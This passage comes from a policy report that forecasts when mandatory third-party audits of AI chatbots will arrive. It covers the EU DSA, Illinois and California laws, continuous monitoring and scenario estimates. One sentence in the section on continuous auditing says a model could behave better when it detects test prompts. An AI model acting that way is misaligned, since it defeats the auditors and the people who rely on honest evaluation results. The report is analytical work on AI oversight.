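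| 31 March 2028 | Latest date to publish ChatGPT's DSA audit |
| 2028 or 2029 | First Illinois audit reports |
| 1 January 2029 | California's registry of AI auditors is due; Illinois officials owe legislators their first report on the act |

The Virginia date comes from Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* and depends on a state commission finishing its recommendations. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of the state senator who wrote SB 813, says the state must certify IVOs by January 2028. The bill's final text requires only the application rules, procedures and criteria by then, so the first IVO may start later. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with California's AI rules without joining the registry, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

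In the United States, 2028 is the earliest year for legally required audit reports, unless Congress or another state acts unusually fast. The first Illinois reports may well come late in that year, because the duties to have a safety framework and to hire an auditor both start on 1 January 2028. Companies already keep frameworks under California's law, but an auditor hired that day would have no record of compliance with the Illinois framework duty to examine. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit beforehand, which could produce a voluntary report in 2027.

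In Europe, ChatGPT's first audit report is due in 2028 at the latest, but OpenAI could finish and publish it in 2027. The first 19 services mostly used the time they had. Their audits were due between 28 August and 4 September 2024, and publication was due between 28 November and 4 December, according to IEU Monitoring. The companies published their risk assessments, which generally come out with the audits, between 22 November and 4 December, according to DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports*. If OpenAI behaves the same way, its report will appear in March 2028. Technically, Europe has already had a legally required audit of a chatbot if any auditor properly tested Grok or Copilot in the audits of X and Bing.

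The two laws leave large gaps even when both are in force.

| Chatbot | DSA audit of the service | Illinois audit of the company |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, at least for search | Very probably |
| Claude | No | Very probably |
| Gemini | Not the standalone chatbot | Very probably |
| Meta AI | Only within Facebook or Instagram, if at all | Very probably |
| Grok | Only within X, if at all | Probably |
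| Copilot | Only within Bing, if at all | Unclear |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi | No | Unclear |

Illinois alone could therefore bring the count to five of nine. But the audits there will cover catastrophic risks, so nobody will have to audit how Claude or the Gemini app responds to a suicidal teenager. If the second milestone referred to chatbots as people use them, current law would clearly cover one of the nine. The Commission could add others as they pass 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under the DSA's timetable, the provider of a chatbot designated in July 2027 would have to publish its first audit by about February 2029.

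### Yearly audits and monthly releases

OpenAI published four system cards for new or updated models between 3 September and 17 November 2026, an average of one every 25 days. At that pace, it would publish about 14 more during ChatGPT's first audited year, and three or four between the end of that year and the deadline for publishing the audit report. This autumn may have been unusually busy, but even at half that pace, the report would describe products that most users no longer have.

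The DSA deals with part of this problem. Each audited period must start no later than the end of the previous one, so every release falls within an audited period. If a company broke a rule for only part of the year, the auditor must give a negative conclusion and say that the breach was temporary. The rules also allow more than one audit a year. But they don't make the findings arrive any sooner, so someone choosing a chatbot for a school in April 2028 would still be reading findings about 2027.

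Continuous auditing is the usual proposal for closing that gap. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining periodic reviews with automated monitoring, and treating each finding as expired once its assumptions no longer hold.

Suppose an auditor finds that ChatGPT directs 95% of users in crisis to help (all numbers here are invented). The finding applies only to a particular model, crisis filter and set of standing instructions. OpenAI's systems would send the auditor a signed notice whenever one of these changed, and the finding would lapse until the auditor had repeated the test. Between notices, the auditor would send 1,000 crisis prompts a day from ordinary accounts to detect unannounced changes. If such a change raised the failure rate from 5% to 8%, daily failures would rise from about 50 to about 80. Chance would very rarely produce a jump that large, so the auditor would probably notice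 within a day.

The same set-up is poor at detecting rare failures. If ChatGPT failed once in 100,000 conversations, sending 1,000 prompts a day would reveal one failure every 100 days on average, and the model might have changed four times by then. So continuous monitoring is good at detecting when a common safeguard breaks, but it can't replace the large samples and internal access that auditors need to assess severe risks.

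It also brings back some older problems. A model could behave better when it detects the daily test prompts, and a company could behave better when it recognises the auditor's accounts. An auditor who is always connected to OpenAI's systems and discusses each alarm with its engineers may start to work like a member of the safety team. Somebody also has to decide what happens when a finding lapses, because users will learn to ignore the expiry if ChatGPT stays on sale with an expired audit for most of the year.

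Simple monitoring of a public chatbot is feasible now, but no current law requires it.

### What could change the pace

A serious incident would probably speed up standardisation the most. The McKesson fraud changed auditing practice within a year, and Congress passed its reform about eight months after Enron went bankrupt. AI companies signed the White House accord less than 11 weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. The attack can't explain Illinois's audit law, though, because the governor signed it ten days before that disclosure. Incidents tend to speed up proposals that already exist, so the text that legislators have ready matters a great deal. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier law, warns that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies and acting too late could leave society exposed. A panicked legislature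 could easily act too early by requiring a detailed checklist that auditors then follow for a decade.

Insurers could require an audit before covering an AI company, much as they supported the testing of electrical products. Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from ordinary policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on those requests quickly, because companies that know they lack cover have a reason to buy a specialised policy, whose seller has a reason to inspect them. Insurers would put more pressure on a hospital that uses a chatbot than on Google, which is rich enough to bear most losses itself.

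Investors in newly listed AI companies such as Anthropic have a different kind of leverage, because a listed company must disclose material risks and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. Directors might commission an audit to show that they took care, or avoid one because, as Cooley notes, a critical report would help the other side in a lawsuit. Investors will probably push for audits only if they think a disaster would cost them more than a delayed release.

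Public procurement may be the quickest way to make audits standard without a new law. A government department can refuse to buy a chatbot that has not been audited recently, and Brundage and colleagues recommend especially strict requirements in health and defence. Business customers made security certification common in the same way, by requiring it from suppliers. However, a company could have the government version of its chatbot audited but not the consumer version.

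Courts could speed audits up or stop them. A judge could suspend the Illinois law, or a European court could rule that the DSA covers only ChatGPT's search features. Lawsuits over harm could instead encourage audits, particularly in California, where following a recognised audit standard will count as relevant evidence. A few large verdicts against unaudited companies would give others a financial reason to be audited.

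### Estimates under three scenarios

Published timetables mostly cover deadlines or technical feasibility, not when audits will be routine. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that Illinois gave the field roughly a year and a half to build the expertise its law needs. Brundage and colleagues may have been roughly right that moderate-assurance audits would be feasible by mid-2026, though adoption is clearly slower. METR's work inside Anthropic this autumn supports their estimate, because METR had some of the access such an audit requires.

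The ranges below are this report's estimates, based on the legal calendar and the four precedents rather than a formula. Each range is meant to have about a 70% chance of containing the true date if its scenario happens, except for milestones listed in the table as possibly never arriving.

| Milestone | Current laws proceed | New rules speed things up | Laws overridden or delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
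| First legally required audit | Late 2027 to March 2028 | Late 2027 to March 2028 | March 2028 to 2029 |
| Most major chatbots covered | Late 2028 to 2029 | Late 2028 to 2029 | 2032 to 2036, if at all |
| Shared criteria in use | 2030 to 2034 | 2029 to 2031 | 2031 to 2038 |
| Results trusted and acted on | 2032 to 2040 | 2030 to 2035 | After 2036, if at all |

If current laws proceed, their schedules largely determine the first two dates. The second also assumes that xAI meets the Illinois thresholds and that all five companies finish an audit by the end of 2029. The estimate for shared criteria is two to six years after the Illinois duty begins. Accountants needed six years to agree on their first common checks, but AI auditors already have several partial standards, and only a few organisations have to agree. The range for the last milestone starts in 2032 because, judging by the Commission's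 case against Meta, a bad finding in 2029 could easily take three years to lead to a penalty. The end of that range is based on how long accountants went without outside inspection.

In the faster scenario, Congress passes something like the FRONTIER Act in the second half of 2027, or the EU and other governments extend mandatory audits to more chatbots. New rules could hardly make the first audit happen sooner, because the bill's deadline for hiring an auditor would fall after the Illinois one. The gains would come later, from federal minimum requirements and the power to suspend a dangerous model without years of proceedings. Other countries might contribute too. Vietnam already requires audits and independent tests of high-risk AI systems, according to Cooley, though a general chatbot may not count as high-risk.

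The third scenario assumes that a court blocks the Illinois law or that Congress overrides it without requiring an equivalent audit. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have barred state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. A similar freeze without audits, passed in mid-2027, would last until mid-2030. If a state then signed an audit law and allowed as much time as Illinois did before the duty took effect, audits would not begin until about 2032. Shared criteria could still emerge through customers and an industry standards body, as they did in information security. Europe's audit of ChatGPT would go ahead, perhaps late if OpenAI disputed its scope.

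Congress could override state law and still require audits. The same June draft called for audits twice a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, although House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal to write recent and pending state laws, including the Illinois one, into federal law before overriding the states. If Congress kept the audit requirement, the result would look more like the second scenario.

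The first scenario seems the most likely, at about 50%, because a divided government makes it difficult to pass any federal law. The other two get about 25% each. That gives chatbot audits a roughly even chance of having passed all four milestones by 2035. Much of the uncertainty comes from AI itself. AI agents already read most of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation, and better ones could make thorough audits much cheaper. They could also make the systems under audit harder to understand, and the history of accounting doesn't help predict which effect will be larger.
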